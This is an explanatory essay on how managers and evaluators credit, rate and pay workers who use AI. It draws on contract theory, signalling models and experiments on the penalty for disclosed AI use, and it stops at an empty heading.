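# How Organisations Give Credit for AI-Assisted Work, and Why It Matters

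## What does it mean to get credit for work done with AI?

Inside an organisation, credit is the share of a result that other people attribute to a worker, and the reputation, pay and promotion that follow. AI-assisted work is work that a named person is responsible for and that an AI system contributed to, anywhere from proofreading to a full first draft. An evaluator (a manager, colleague, code reviewer, client or HR specialist) has to decide how much of the work to attribute to that person. Sometimes the person receives an AI penalty, which is a lower rating or lower pay for the same output when evaluators believe that AI contributed. Some employers instead reward AI use.

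Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm has to write a report for a client. She gives an AI model her notes and the client's figures and asks for a draft. She then spends an afternoon cutting two sections, correcting a growth rate and rewriting the recommendations. Without AI, the job would have taken her four days. Her manager, who has seen only the finished report, likes it and sends it to the client.

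A manager who credits an employee for a report she wrote with AI could be crediting the output, her effort or her ability. The output is the report itself, which has the same value to the client, and so to the firm, whether it took an afternoon or four days. Her effort is the time and care she put in and the tedium she put up with. Her ability is what he can expect of her, based on the report, next year, with a bigger client, or in a meeting where somebody asks why she wants to close the Leeds office and she has no model to consult.

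Before AI, managers rarely had to choose between giving credit for output, effort or knowledge. A good report took time and knowledge, so they could infer both from the output, though luck, an old template or a helpful colleague sometimes misled them. AI makes that inference less reliable. An expert who used the model only to do the typing and a novice who forwarded its draft unread may hand in much the same pages. Knowing how much of the text each party wrote doesn't help either. As Ye (2026) points out in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a person may write every sentence when the system has shaped the central angle, and a system may generate most of the text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a theory paper on academic research assistants, uses the term "effort laundering" for the worst case, in which an assistant produces a polished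 literature review with little thought and the supervisor struggles to tell it from the work of somebody diligent and able.

Trained evaluators also struggle to recognise AI-written work. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers, which scored half a grade boundary above those of real students. Employers may still be able to learn about ability from good work, however. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model a labour market in which each worker submits S = f(θ, A) + h, where f(θ, A) is her own output, which rises with her ability θ and effort A, and h is output bought from an AI system. Firms observe only the total. If workers can buy AI output but cannot sell their own on the side, there is always an equilibrium in which firms can still work out everyone's ability. Less able workers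 add AI output to their own, which raises the standard that more able workers must reach to distinguish themselves. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able end up working harder than they did before. As the price of AI falls towards zero, effort collapses and no worker gains from distinguishing herself.

For an office report, AI already costs almost nothing compared with a day of an analyst's time. In the model, every worker also uses AI equally well, which helps the firms considerably. In earlier work by Frankel and Kartik, people differ in how skilfully they can game a signal, and that difference reduces what an observer can learn from it. Colleagues in a real office differ in this way too, so the analyst's manager probably learns less from the report than the firms in the model would.

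### Paying for what nobody can see

The manager's difficulty is much older than AI. An employer sees what an employee produces but little of how hard she worked, so it has to infer her effort when deciding pay and promotion. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the firm, or the manager on its behalf) hires an agent (the analyst) whose actions it cannot fully observe. Moral hazard is the risk that the agent then acts in her own interest at the firm's expense, for instance by working less hard.

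Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for working out how a principal, such as a manager, should pay an agent whose effort he can't observe. In the simplest version, output is x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is everything outside her control, such as an easy client. If the manager could observe e, he would pay for it directly. He sees only x, so the best contract pays more when that output is more likely to have come from high effort than from low, and less when the reverse is true. Holmström (2016) writes in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the contract works as if the principal were making inferences like a statistician.

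Adding the AI system's contribution, m, gives x = e + m + ε. Suppose that 80% of diligent analysts and 20% of careless ones used to turn in reports this good, so diligent analysts were four times as likely to do so. If AI lifts the careless group to 60% while the diligent group stays at 80%, diligent analysts are only a third more likely to do so, and the same report should change the manager's opinion, and the bonus, much less.

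An employer has a reason to ask whether an analyst used AI, and for what. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal is worth using in a contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did beyond what the output already shows. The analyst's answer will often add such information, but an admission that every analyst in the firm would have to make does not.

The principle holds cleanly only for jobs with one kind of effort, though, and most jobs have several. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the prize, gives the example of a schoolteacher. If her salary depends on test scores, she neglects her students' curiosity and independent thinking, which are hard to measure, so a fixed salary may serve the school better even though the scores are informative. AI use looks similar. A firm can easily count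 how often the analyst opened the AI tool, but it can hardly measure how carefully she reviewed the draft. If the firm rewards or punishes her based on the count, she may take less care.

Firms use performance pay sparingly, and most employees are on fixed pay. They keep working partly because of what Holmström called career concerns. In his model, output depends on effort and ability, and the employer observes neither. Good output is evidence of high ability, so competition among employers pushes up the employee's wage the next year. An employee on a flat salary therefore works hard to look able. Because this incentive is uneven over a lifetime, people starting out may work excessively hard while older people tend to slack off, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016).

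Most of what the analyst stands to gain or lose from the report is in her future career. Her salary this month does not depend on it, but her next post might. Career concerns motivate people to work because others can mistake their effort for ability. Others can also mistake the AI system's contribution, m, for the analyst's ability, so she has a motive both to use the system and to keep quiet about it.

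### A team of two, one of whom draws no salary

Managers have a further problem when several people produce one thing. In Holmström's model of teams, which Border (2004) restates in *Moral hazard in teams*, members cannot observe each other's effort and everyone sees only the total output, so nobody can tell who slacked. Suppose two colleagues split the proceeds equally and one more hour of work from either of them adds £100. Whoever works the hour receives £50, so each stops working once they value an hour of leisure at more than £50, though the pair would gain from going on. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that firms have owners because an outsider can run a scheme in which payments need not add up to the output, and so can withhold money from everyone when the result falls short.

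The analyst and her AI model are also a team with one visible output, but the manager cannot pay or promote the model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) write in *Teaming Up with AI* that well-designed monetary incentives can align human workers with a common goal, whereas the response of AI agents to incentives is less clear and depends on how developers trained them. Because the model has no career, only the analyst can free-ride. When two human colleagues share a report, one can gain the credit the other loses, but any credit the manager withholds from the analyst because of the AI goes to nobody.

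Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, under any scheme that pays on accuracy alone, the payment needed to prevent that free-riding grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. If the AI errs with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), her finished work is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). When p is small, her effort barely changes the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check costs the analyst the equivalent of £20 and catches every error, and that without a check she catches none. If the AI gets one report in ten wrong, checking raises her chance of a correct report by ten percentage points, so it pays her to check only if a correct report earns her at least £200. If the AI gets one in a hundred wrong, a correct report must earn her at least £2,000.

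### Where credit goes, and how AI use comes to light

The analyst gets credit in several ways, some faster than others. Her reputation among colleagues, which decides who asks for her on the next project, can change in an afternoon. Appraisal ratings put impressions on record, and any bonus usually follows the rating. Promotion is slower and depends on how she compares with her colleagues. In a model by Lazear and Rosen, the firm motivates people by committing to promote the most productive of them, so penalising one analyst for using AI improves a colleague's chances of promotion.

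Workers carry credit to other employers when they are hired. Evidence on this comes from online labour platforms, where researchers can see every application. Before generative AI, a tailored cover letter took time to write, and able workers needed less of it. Galdin and Silbert's *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) attributes the letter's value as a signal to this difference. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui and colleagues estimate that after one platform introduced an AI writing tool, the link between a letter's quality and the chance of a callback fell by half. The weight of a worker's reputation score in interview decisions rose by 22%, with no comparable change for job offers. Reputation may be a poor substitute for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics an employer can observe on the platform explain only about 3% of the variation in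 workers' ability. Employers inside a firm know their people much better, but they too may fall back on past reputation when they stop trusting written work.

All of this depends on whether the manager learns that the analyst used AI. She may tell him, which is disclosure, but even an honest account can be wrong, because *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it. The firm's own AI tools may keep system logs, but these miss whatever she does on a personal account. Such shadow use, meaning AI use at work that the employer does not know about, is one reason *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) treats ChatGPT in the workplace as a principal-agent problem, in which the employee has information that the employer lacks. The manager may also suspect AI use from the style of the work, and an analyst who never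 used AI can be penalised as a result. Finally, someone else may discover use that she did not disclose, which is exposure, as when a client finds an invented source in a footnote.

None of these routes tells the manager much about what the AI did. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that software that traces who wrote or changed each passage misses how the AI shaped the goals and requirements earlier in the conversation, because it starts from the finished text. Ye reads the paper's findings as evidence that AI may have little influence on the general direction of a piece of work but more on small decisions, which users do not always recognise as the AI's. The analyst might sincerely say that the recommendations are all hers even though the model chose the three options she compared.

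How managers assign credit affects who adopts AI, as well as whether the analyst is treated fairly. A worker who expects to lose credit for using AI may go back to spending four days on a report that could take an afternoon. Credit also affects how carefully people check the output. Readers of the finished report can't see that the analyst corrected the growth rate, and if nobody ever credits her for such corrections, she has less reason to look for the next error. It also affects whether people are honest about using AI. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists used AI widely for drafting and translation but were often reluctant to discuss it with colleagues, who might take it for laziness. A newsroom where people hide their use of AI cannot agree on which uses are acceptable.

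### How to read the experiments

If AI users in a firm get lower ratings than other staff, evaluators may be penalising AI, or weaker staff may be turning to AI more often. A simple comparison can't separate the two explanations. Research on pay faces the same problem. When an American car-glass company switched from fixed wages to piece rates, output per worker rose by 44%, but Lazear found that only about half of this came from the incentive and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. Random assignment removes the problem. The researcher decides by lottery who sees the AI label or whose AI use becomes visible, so on average the groups differ in nothing else.

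Most studies of credit are vignette experiments, in which participants judge a described person or a sample of work and the researcher randomly varies one detail. These experiments are cheap and tightly controlled, but they measure what people say about a stranger, usually with no money at stake and no shared history. A field experiment randomly varies conditions in real paid work. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), for example, some workers learned that the feedback on their job would show how much they had relied on AI, and how they responded affected their results. This is stronger evidence about behaviour, but it comes from one kind of task for one employer and may not apply to office relationships that last for years.

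To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert results into an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a vignette study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 knowledge workers at one technology company to imagine writing a text with a partner, randomly either a colleague or an AI system, and to divide the authorship on a scale from −3 (all mine) through 0 (equal) to +3 (all the partner's). When each side wrote half the text, participants claimed more of the authorship with AI (an average of −0.67) than with a colleague (−0.16). Dividing the gap of 0.51 by the standard deviation of about 0.82 gives a d of roughly 0.6. He and colleagues used a different measure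 because their data were lopsided, and also classed the difference as moderate.

For nearly all the contributions in the study, participants answering as the writer gave an AI less authorship than a colleague for the same help. The scale split authorship between the writer and the partner, so the writer kept more when the partner was an AI. This suggests that the analyst would give herself more credit for work done with an AI than with a colleague, but the study doesn't show that her manager would agree.

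## Do workers get less credit when others know they used AI?

Recent experiments suggest that the analyst's manager would give her less credit than she gives herself. Several research teams have asked people to rate, hire or pay workers who differ only in whether they used AI, and on average the AI users are treated worse. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), a paper on how AI affects whether workers ask each other for help, describes it as "fairly established" that workers think worse of colleagues who use AI. But the size of the penalty varies a good deal, and some evaluators prefer AI users.

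### What colleagues make of help from a machine

Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, began studying the subject after employees at several organisations told her that they hesitated to use generative AI. They worried less about the quality of the output than about what the people around them would think. She and two Duke professors ran four experiments with 4,439 participants, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it hard to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

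Reif and colleagues started from attribution theory, the social psychology of how people explain each other's behaviour. If the analyst asks a colleague for help with a forecast, onlookers can explain this by her circumstances (the forecast was hard, the deadline was short) or by her ability (she isn't much good at forecasts). Earlier studies had shown that onlookers sometimes blame the person even when the circumstances explain the request. The researchers expected the same to happen with help from AI.

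*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes a first study in which 497 participants imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work, then predicted how their managers and colleagues would see them. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone which tool they had used. Both groups imagined using software, so the difference comes from what people associate with AI in particular.

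The next experiment showed that the worry was justified. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than employees in either other group. Reif and colleagues used 384 versions of the description, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation. None of these details changed the penalty, though Reif had thought that a 25-year-old might fare differently from somebody over 40.

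The gap between AI users and unaided employees is easy to explain without prejudice against AI, since good work is weaker evidence of a person's ability when AI helped produce it. Reif and colleagues call this "attributional ambiguity" in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster on an early version of the research. The gap between AI users and people who had human help is harder to explain this way, because a colleague's help also makes it unclear who could do what. Perhaps participants thought AI takes over more of a job than a colleague would, or that only a certain sort of person uses it.

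Participants have no money at stake when they only give ratings, so Reif and colleagues ran a hiring experiment in which they did. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 participants then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing that their pay would depend on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either. Managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users.

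So the same line in a candidate's file counted against her with one manager and for her with another. Reif and colleagues did not assign the managers their AI habits, so the difference could come from something that goes along with those habits, such as working in a software company. Other evidence also suggests that AI habits matter, though. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure* (2026), a code-review experiment at Microsoft, detected no penalty for disclosing AI use.

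In the last of their four experiments, Reif and colleagues tried to explain why managers turn AI users down. They asked 1,006 participants to judge candidates for a manual job, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI, and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI themselves were more likely to think the AI users lazy, and therefore less suitable, especially for the manual job. For the email job, participants rated AI users as slightly better suited than the rest. Shein (2025) gives the same account in *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers*, reporting that perceived laziness explained the rejections and that the bad impression faded when AI was useful for the task.

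Evaluators who hear that a candidate uses AI seem to suspect that she is lazy, which makes her less suitable for the job, but also to recognise that she has a useful tool, which makes her more suitable. When the job is writing notes by hand, the tool doesn't help, and only the suspicion of laziness remains. One weakness of this explanation is that Reif and colleagues measured how lazy each candidate seemed rather than varying it at random, so participants who disliked a candidate for some other reason may also have called her lazy.

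People who decide what to pay for finished work seem to judge AI users much more harshly than the participants in that experiment did, even in jobs where AI plainly helps. The participants were assessing whether somebody would suit a job she hadn't started. The analyst may therefore have more to fear than the experiment suggests, although AI is obviously useful for writing a client report.

### Thirty per cent off

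The evidence on pay comes mainly from *The AI Penalization Effect* by Jin Kim, Shane Schweitzer, Christoph Riedl and David De Cremer (2025). In one experiment, participants offered a designer who had used AI $33 on average, 30% less than the $47 they offered one who hadn't. In another, participants divided a $1 bonus between two workers, and gave 35 cents to the one who had used AI and 65 cents to the one who hadn't. The gap is probably wider here because giving one worker more meant giving the other less.

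People may be stingier with imaginary money, so Kim and colleagues also had participants set bonuses for real gig workers, people who take on short jobs one at a time. Workers who had used AI got $2.28 on average, and workers who hadn't got $3.27. This is the same 30% gap as with imaginary money, which is some evidence that people make similar choices when someone really receives the money. However, the sums were small, and the participants would never deal with the workers again.

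Participants gave a raise to a worker who had become more productive in 79% of cases if she had done so without AI, and in 52% if she had used it. Her employer benefits from the extra output in both cases. If managers behaved like these participants, a firm that urged its staff to use AI to get more done would give fewer raises to those who did so than to those who became more productive without it.

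Kim and colleagues also compared help from AI with help from a person. On average, participants paid $48.6 to a worker who had no help, $53.6 (about a tenth more) to one who had help from another person, and $35.3 (over a quarter less) to one who had help from AI. Some participants may have assumed that the human helper would want a share of the money. That could explain why human help raised pay, but not why AI help lowered it.

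This result is almost the opposite of how people see their own work. The writers in He and colleagues' study kept more of the authorship when they shared it with an AI than when they shared it with a colleague. The analyst and her manager could therefore disagree about her report in good faith, because she thinks of the model as a tool that deserves no credit, while he thinks it did her job.

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, up from 11 studies with 3,846 in the May 2025 version. The penalty appeared across different tasks, kinds of worker, and forms and timings of pay, whatever participants thought of the quality of the output. The expectation that AI-assisted work will be worse therefore can't fully explain it.

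Evaluators seem to be reacting to how much credit they think the worker deserves. In the 2025 version, Kim and colleagues found that participants paid AI users less because they thought these workers deserved less credit for the result. In the 2026 version, they traced the lower pay further back to two perceptions. Perceived effort is how hard the evaluator thinks the person worked, and perceived agency is how far the evaluator sees the person as the source of the main idea or creative contribution.

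Effort and agency often go together, but a worker can show one without much of the other. If the analyst decides on her own that the client should close the Leeds office, works out why, and has the model write it up in ten minutes, she has put little effort into the writing but the idea is hers. If she instead gets the idea from the model and spends two days checking the figures behind it, she has worked hard, but her manager may well feel that the recommendation isn't hers.

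Kim and colleagues found that workers who did the creative core of a task themselves recovered most of the lost pay. This suggests that agency matters a lot, since these workers still saved time on everything else, although doing the central part by hand presumably made them look more hard-working too. An analyst who says only "I used AI" doesn't tell her manager which parts she did herself. In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, Riedl suggests that when a worker discloses AI use without details, managers seem to assume that she used it in a way that reduced her agency. If he is right, the analyst will get roughly the credit due to somebody who let the model choose the recommendations.

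Participants also docked AI users less when the employment contract did not permit them to cut the bonus. The penalty therefore depends partly on how much freedom evaluators have. A contract does not necessarily change their opinion of the worker, and they can still act on that opinion when they hand out discretionary bonuses or recommend people for promotion.

### Paying to take the money away

A client who offers a designer $33 instead of $47 saves $14, so a low offer may come as much from wanting to save money as from disapproval. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) removed the motive of saving money by making participants pay to punish.

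Niszczota and Grützner first had 143 people in the UK count emojis in five grids, such as frogs scattered among broccoli. Participants earned a flat £1 plus 20p for each correct count. Most could press a button to see the count from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This count was always right because the researchers used only grids that the model had counted correctly. Some of the participants with the button knew that other people would see how many times they had pressed it, and others reported the number themselves. A few participants had no model to consult.

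The researchers then recruited a sample of the UK population, 491 people after exclusions, and gave each of them 40p to keep or to spend on destroying strangers' bonuses. Economists call this a money-burning game. Each penny spent removed 5p from a stranger's bonus, so 20p destroyed the full £1, and nobody gained from the loss. Every stranger had counted all five grids correctly. Participants made a decision for each of 13 cases (no access to the model, and zero to five uses, either observed or self-reported), and the researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random.

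| Grids on which the stranger used the model | Share of bonus destroyed, observed use | Share of bonus destroyed, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of strangers who never had access to the model, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI. The share destroyed rose from there with each extra use of the model, up to 36%. Niszczota and Grützner describe that figure as a share of the user's earnings, but participants could destroy only the bonus. Someone who had earned £2, including the flat fee, lost about 36p, and destroying that much cost the average participant about 7p. Half the participants destroyed 20% or less of the heaviest users' bonus, but some destroyed much more, which raised the average.

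Participants rated heavier LLM users as lazier and less competent, and those who gave higher laziness ratings burned more money. Niszczota and Grützner warn that people may have wanted their ratings to match what they had done with the money. Participants who often used LLMs increased the punishment less as the other person's use rose, much as the managers in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment were kinder to AI users if they used AI themselves. Knowing a lot about LLMs or being keen on technology generally made no difference to this.

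Participants judged every level of use in turn, which may have encouraged them to scale their punishment neatly. The pattern held when Niszczota and Grützner looked only at each person's first block of decisions, but even that block could contain six levels of use. The task is a bigger limitation, because counting frogs takes only effort. Somebody who presses the button five times has done none of the work the bonus was for, and has contributed no ideas, corrections or judgement. The analyst, who cut two sections and corrected a growth rate, has a much stronger claim to credit. The experiment is good evidence that some people will pay to penalise a shortcut, but weaker evidence of how they would treat somebody who used AI for one part of a longer job.

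Participants burned more of a stranger's money when she claimed not to have used the model than when they could see that she hadn't. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that honest workers are in a double bind, since people punish them for using AI and doubt them when they say they did not. The figures in the table make this bind look fairly weak. A stranger who truthfully reported no use lost about 2p more out of £1 than one whose non-use was visible, and her loss was statistically indistinguishable from that of somebody with no access to the model. People who admitted to using the model every time lost slightly less than people who were observed doing so. Everyone in the self-report group also had to make a statement, whereas an office worker can keep quiet.

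### One email, 961 colleagues

Atlassian, which sells workplace software such as Jira, compared disclosing AI use with not mentioning it in an experiment with 961 full-time knowledge workers in the United States, between 30 March and 7 April 2026. Every participant read the same email summarising a business proposal from a fictional colleague, along with a short note about how the colleague had done the work. For one group, the note didn't mention AI. For the others, it mentioned AI in more or less detail and with different reasons for using it.

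Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project if the note mentioned AI. This is one of the more realistic outcomes in any of these experiments, because people in large organisations get noticed through recommendations like this. Atlassian's headline is instead that participants rated the colleague as "10x lazier". That ratio is hard to interpret because the company's text doesn't give the two percentages behind it. The share of participants who called the colleague lazy could have risen from 2% to 20%, or from 8% to 80%.

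Ratings also depended on the reason the colleague gave for using AI. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 45% of participants gave a good rating for effort and 43% would recommend the colleague. When it said that AI had helped to support the team and the client, the figures were 56% and 51%. This fits Reif's suggestion that evaluators may be guessing what AI users do with the time they save, since a colleague who mentions only saving time could have used it to work less. Participants still thought considerably better of colleagues whose notes didn't mention AI.

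Reif and colleagues compared AI users with people who had help from elsewhere or did without, whereas Atlassian compared a colleague who mentioned AI with one who didn't mention it but might have used it too. In a separate survey of 1,006 knowledge workers that Atlassian ran a few weeks later, 94% had used AI at work in the previous month, so many of the 961 evaluators were probably marking down a colleague for something they did themselves. They may have assumed that the colleague who didn't mention AI wrote the email unaided, or they may have found the mention of AI slightly off-putting. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either way, the analyst's manager could penalise her for mentioning AI in a firm where everybody uses it.

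Atlassian also asked participants how their own teams regarded AI, on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Participants whose colleagues and leaders celebrated AI use imposed almost no laziness penalty, and they rated the AI user as more efficient than the silent colleague. Atlassian concludes that leaders should change the culture by using AI visibly themselves and treating it as a shared tool. That is plausible, but the company didn't randomly assign participants to cultures. It notes that workplaces that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology and similar fields, and people who choose those jobs may have liked AI from the start. The advice also suits Atlassian's business, since its customers are companies adopting new software. The 24-point penalty is a less convenient finding for the company and comes from random assignment, so it deserves more confidence than the advice.

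### From a stranger's verdict to a career

Vignette experiments are well suited to showing that evaluators react to AI use itself, and the same reaction has appeared in ratings, hiring choices, fees, bonuses and recommendations. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) reports it among specialists too, in a study of 1,026 engineers who rated the same piece of code. Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona has found that people trust a worker less after she admits to using AI. Some of this probably happens in real offices as well.

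The size of the penalty in real workplaces is much harder to estimate. Participants judging a stranger have little to go on besides the fact that she used AI, whereas the analyst's manager has read her other reports and seen her in meetings. Reif told Dolan that she can't say what happens when somebody with a long-standing reputation for hard work starts to use AI, and that the effect may be weaker between people who know each other.

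*Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, from FIU News, describes an experiment on an advertising agency that partly tests this question. Participants first learned that an employee had a strong reputation for creativity. The employee then said either that AI had helped with the creative work or that it had only done administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings. AI use damaged the employee's standing despite the reputation. Participants were also less keen to work with a colleague who relied on AI, according to the university's second account, *AI may boost productivity, but it can hurt a creator's reputation*.

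Admitting only to administrative use softened the reaction slightly, whereas Kim and colleagues found that workers who keep the creative core recover most of the penalty. Participants may not have believed the advertising employee's own account of how they used AI. People may also judge pay and reputation differently, and be willing to pay for a job in which AI did the dull parts while still doubting the person who did it. A manager who has worked with the analyst for six years could give her the benefit of the doubt in a way that participants, who read only a sentence about someone's reputation, cannot.

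If a manager wonders whether a worker understands her case for closing an office, he can ask her to explain it and correct his first impression within minutes. Participants in a vignette experiment can't question the worker. However, they soon forget her, while a manager may hold on to a bad impression until the annual review and record it there.

Promotion depends on how a worker ranks against rivals. The experiments measure how far an AI user falls behind someone who didn't use AI or didn't mention it. If nearly everyone competing for a post uses AI, and the manager knows it, an equal penalty for all of them leaves their ranking unchanged. The analyst loses out only if the manager knows about her AI use but not her rivals'. A 24-point penalty in an experiment might therefore have no effect on her promotion, or it might lose her the job, depending on which rivals have disclosed their own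 use.

The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, describes a worker named Aubrey who spent more than a year on a project to speed up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present it to senior leadership as though the AI model Claude had done it. When she gave Claude some credit but made clear that she had done most of the work, the manager interrupted to say that she had built the whole thing in a minute with AI. Her next review was lukewarm, and the manager admitted that the episode had counted against her. The manager had known Aubrey for over a year, but that didn't protect her. The manager may also have had a reason to credit AI, since it made a better story for the leadership. The vignettes don't give evaluators that kind of motive.

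In the same article, Deepak, an IT developer at a large company in India, says he began openly crediting his coding agents. His managers soon attributed all his good work to the agents, and he believes this held up a promotion. He may be right, but neither he nor his managers can know what would have happened if he had said nothing. To measure the effect of disclosure, an employer would have to decide at random which managers learn about their staff's AI use, then follow ratings, raises and promotions for several years. None of these experiments has followed workers for that long.

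## Is it reasonable to give less credit for AI-assisted work?

An evaluator who gives someone less credit for using AI could be prejudiced, or could be reasonably treating the work as weaker evidence of that person's ability. One way to tell is to calculate how much a good report should change the evaluator's opinion of its author.

Imagine a firm with 100 strong analysts and 100 weak ones, who each write one report. Without AI, strong analysts write a good report 80% of the time and weak analysts 30% of the time. The manager receives 110 good reports, 80 of them from strong analysts, so a good report has a 73% chance of coming from a strong analyst. Suppose AI raises the success rates to 90% and 75%. The manager now receives 165 good reports, 90 of them from strong analysts, so the chance drops to 55%, compared with 50% for an analyst picked at random.

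| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong analysts who write a good report | 80% | 90% |
| Weak analysts who write a good report | 30% | 75% |
| Chance that the author of a good report is strong | 73% | 55% |
| Chance that the author of a bad report is strong | 22% | 29% |

A manager is right to be less impressed by the author of a good report if she had help from AI, even if he has no complaint about the report itself, because most weak analysts could now produce one like it.

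By the same reasoning, he should think a little better of the author of a bad report when analysts use AI. Strong analysts write 20 of the 90 bad reports (22%) without AI, and 10 of the 35 (29%) with it. Averaged over all 200 reports, his estimate of the chance that the author is strong is 50% in both cases, because the firm has 100 strong analysts either way. AI use on its own should therefore pull ratings towards the middle without lowering the average.

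This reasoning can justify thinking less of the author of a good email or design because she used AI. It can't justify the choices of participants in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment who turned down daily AI users, because they had no piece of work to discount. They needed another reason, such as a belief that less capable people use AI more.

### How much does AI blur the difference?

The example assumes that AI helps weak analysts much more than strong ones. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found this pattern in early 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now very dated. They gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT on the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41 for people without ChatGPT and 0.14 for people with it,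 on a scale where 0 means the first grade didn't predict the second at all and 1 means it predicted it perfectly. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades improved by one or two points out of seven, while those with high first grades scored about the same and finished sooner.

These were generic tasks that a chatbot could do from a short prompt, whereas a client report leaves more room for skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI often helps weaker performers most, but that gaps can persist or widen when a task is ambiguous or calls for judgement. Using data from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, *Performance Manipulation* (2026) finds that strong entrants put in about twice as much creative effort as weak ones, but only slightly more routine effort, such as trying out settings one after another. If analysts are similar,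 the manager can still learn something from an analyst's choice of recommendations, even when he learns little from her prose.

The argument reverses if AI helps strong people more. Suppose it raised strong analysts' chance of writing a good report from 80% to 95% and left weak analysts' chance at 30%. A good report would then have a 76% chance of coming from a strong analyst, up from 73%, and the manager should think slightly better of its author for having used AI. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) model this in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, where the effect on evaluators depends on how closely each person's boost from AI correlates with their expertise.

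They then ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and employers and investors guessed the writers' expertise. The evaluators' errors were 4–9% larger when the writers had ChatGPT, because it helped the less expert writers slightly more. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped the experts more, and the evaluators guessed more accurately when writers had it. The manager's average error rises by about 29% in the worked example, so the example probably overstates how much harder AI makes it to judge ability, at least for pitches.

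Some recruiters seem to follow the reasoning in the example. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, reports that when recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written without a model.

### Do weaker workers use AI more?

If weak analysts use AI more often than strong ones, a manager can justify a lower average rating for AI users. Suppose that 60 of the 100 weak analysts use AI, and 40 of the 100 strong ones. An AI user then has a 40% chance of being strong before anybody reads her report. A good report raises that chance to 44%, but someone who wrote a good report unaided has an 80% chance of being strong.

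If instead 60 strong analysts and 40 weak ones use AI, the penalty disappears. A good report has a 64% chance of coming from a strong analyst whether or not its author used AI. A good report written with AI is weaker evidence of skill, but the larger share of strong analysts among AI users makes up for this. A manager who wants to mark down AI users therefore needs to know what share of them are strong analysts.

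The evidence suggests that people who use AI at work are less experienced, but not that they are less able. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials covering 4,867 software developers at three companies, and found that less experienced developers were more likely to take up an AI coding assistant and gained more from it. Managers already know how long their staff have been in the job, so they would learn something new from their staff's AI use only if, among people with the same experience, the weaker ones used AI more.

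Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, come closest to testing this. They linked a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records. ChatGPT users were younger and less experienced than other workers, yet they had earned slightly more before ChatGPT existed. Earnings are a rough measure of ability, but the manager would need ChatGPT users to have earned less. In a Korean survey, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers with a four-year degree were also much more likely to use AI than those with only a high school education.

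Neither survey establishes how people of different ability use AI. Weak analysts might forward whole AI-written drafts while strong ones only ask AI for criticism, and a manager who knew this could reasonably treat a forwarded draft as a bad sign. But he would be judging how an analyst used AI, and the fact that she used it at all would still be poor evidence against her.

### Paying for the report or for its author

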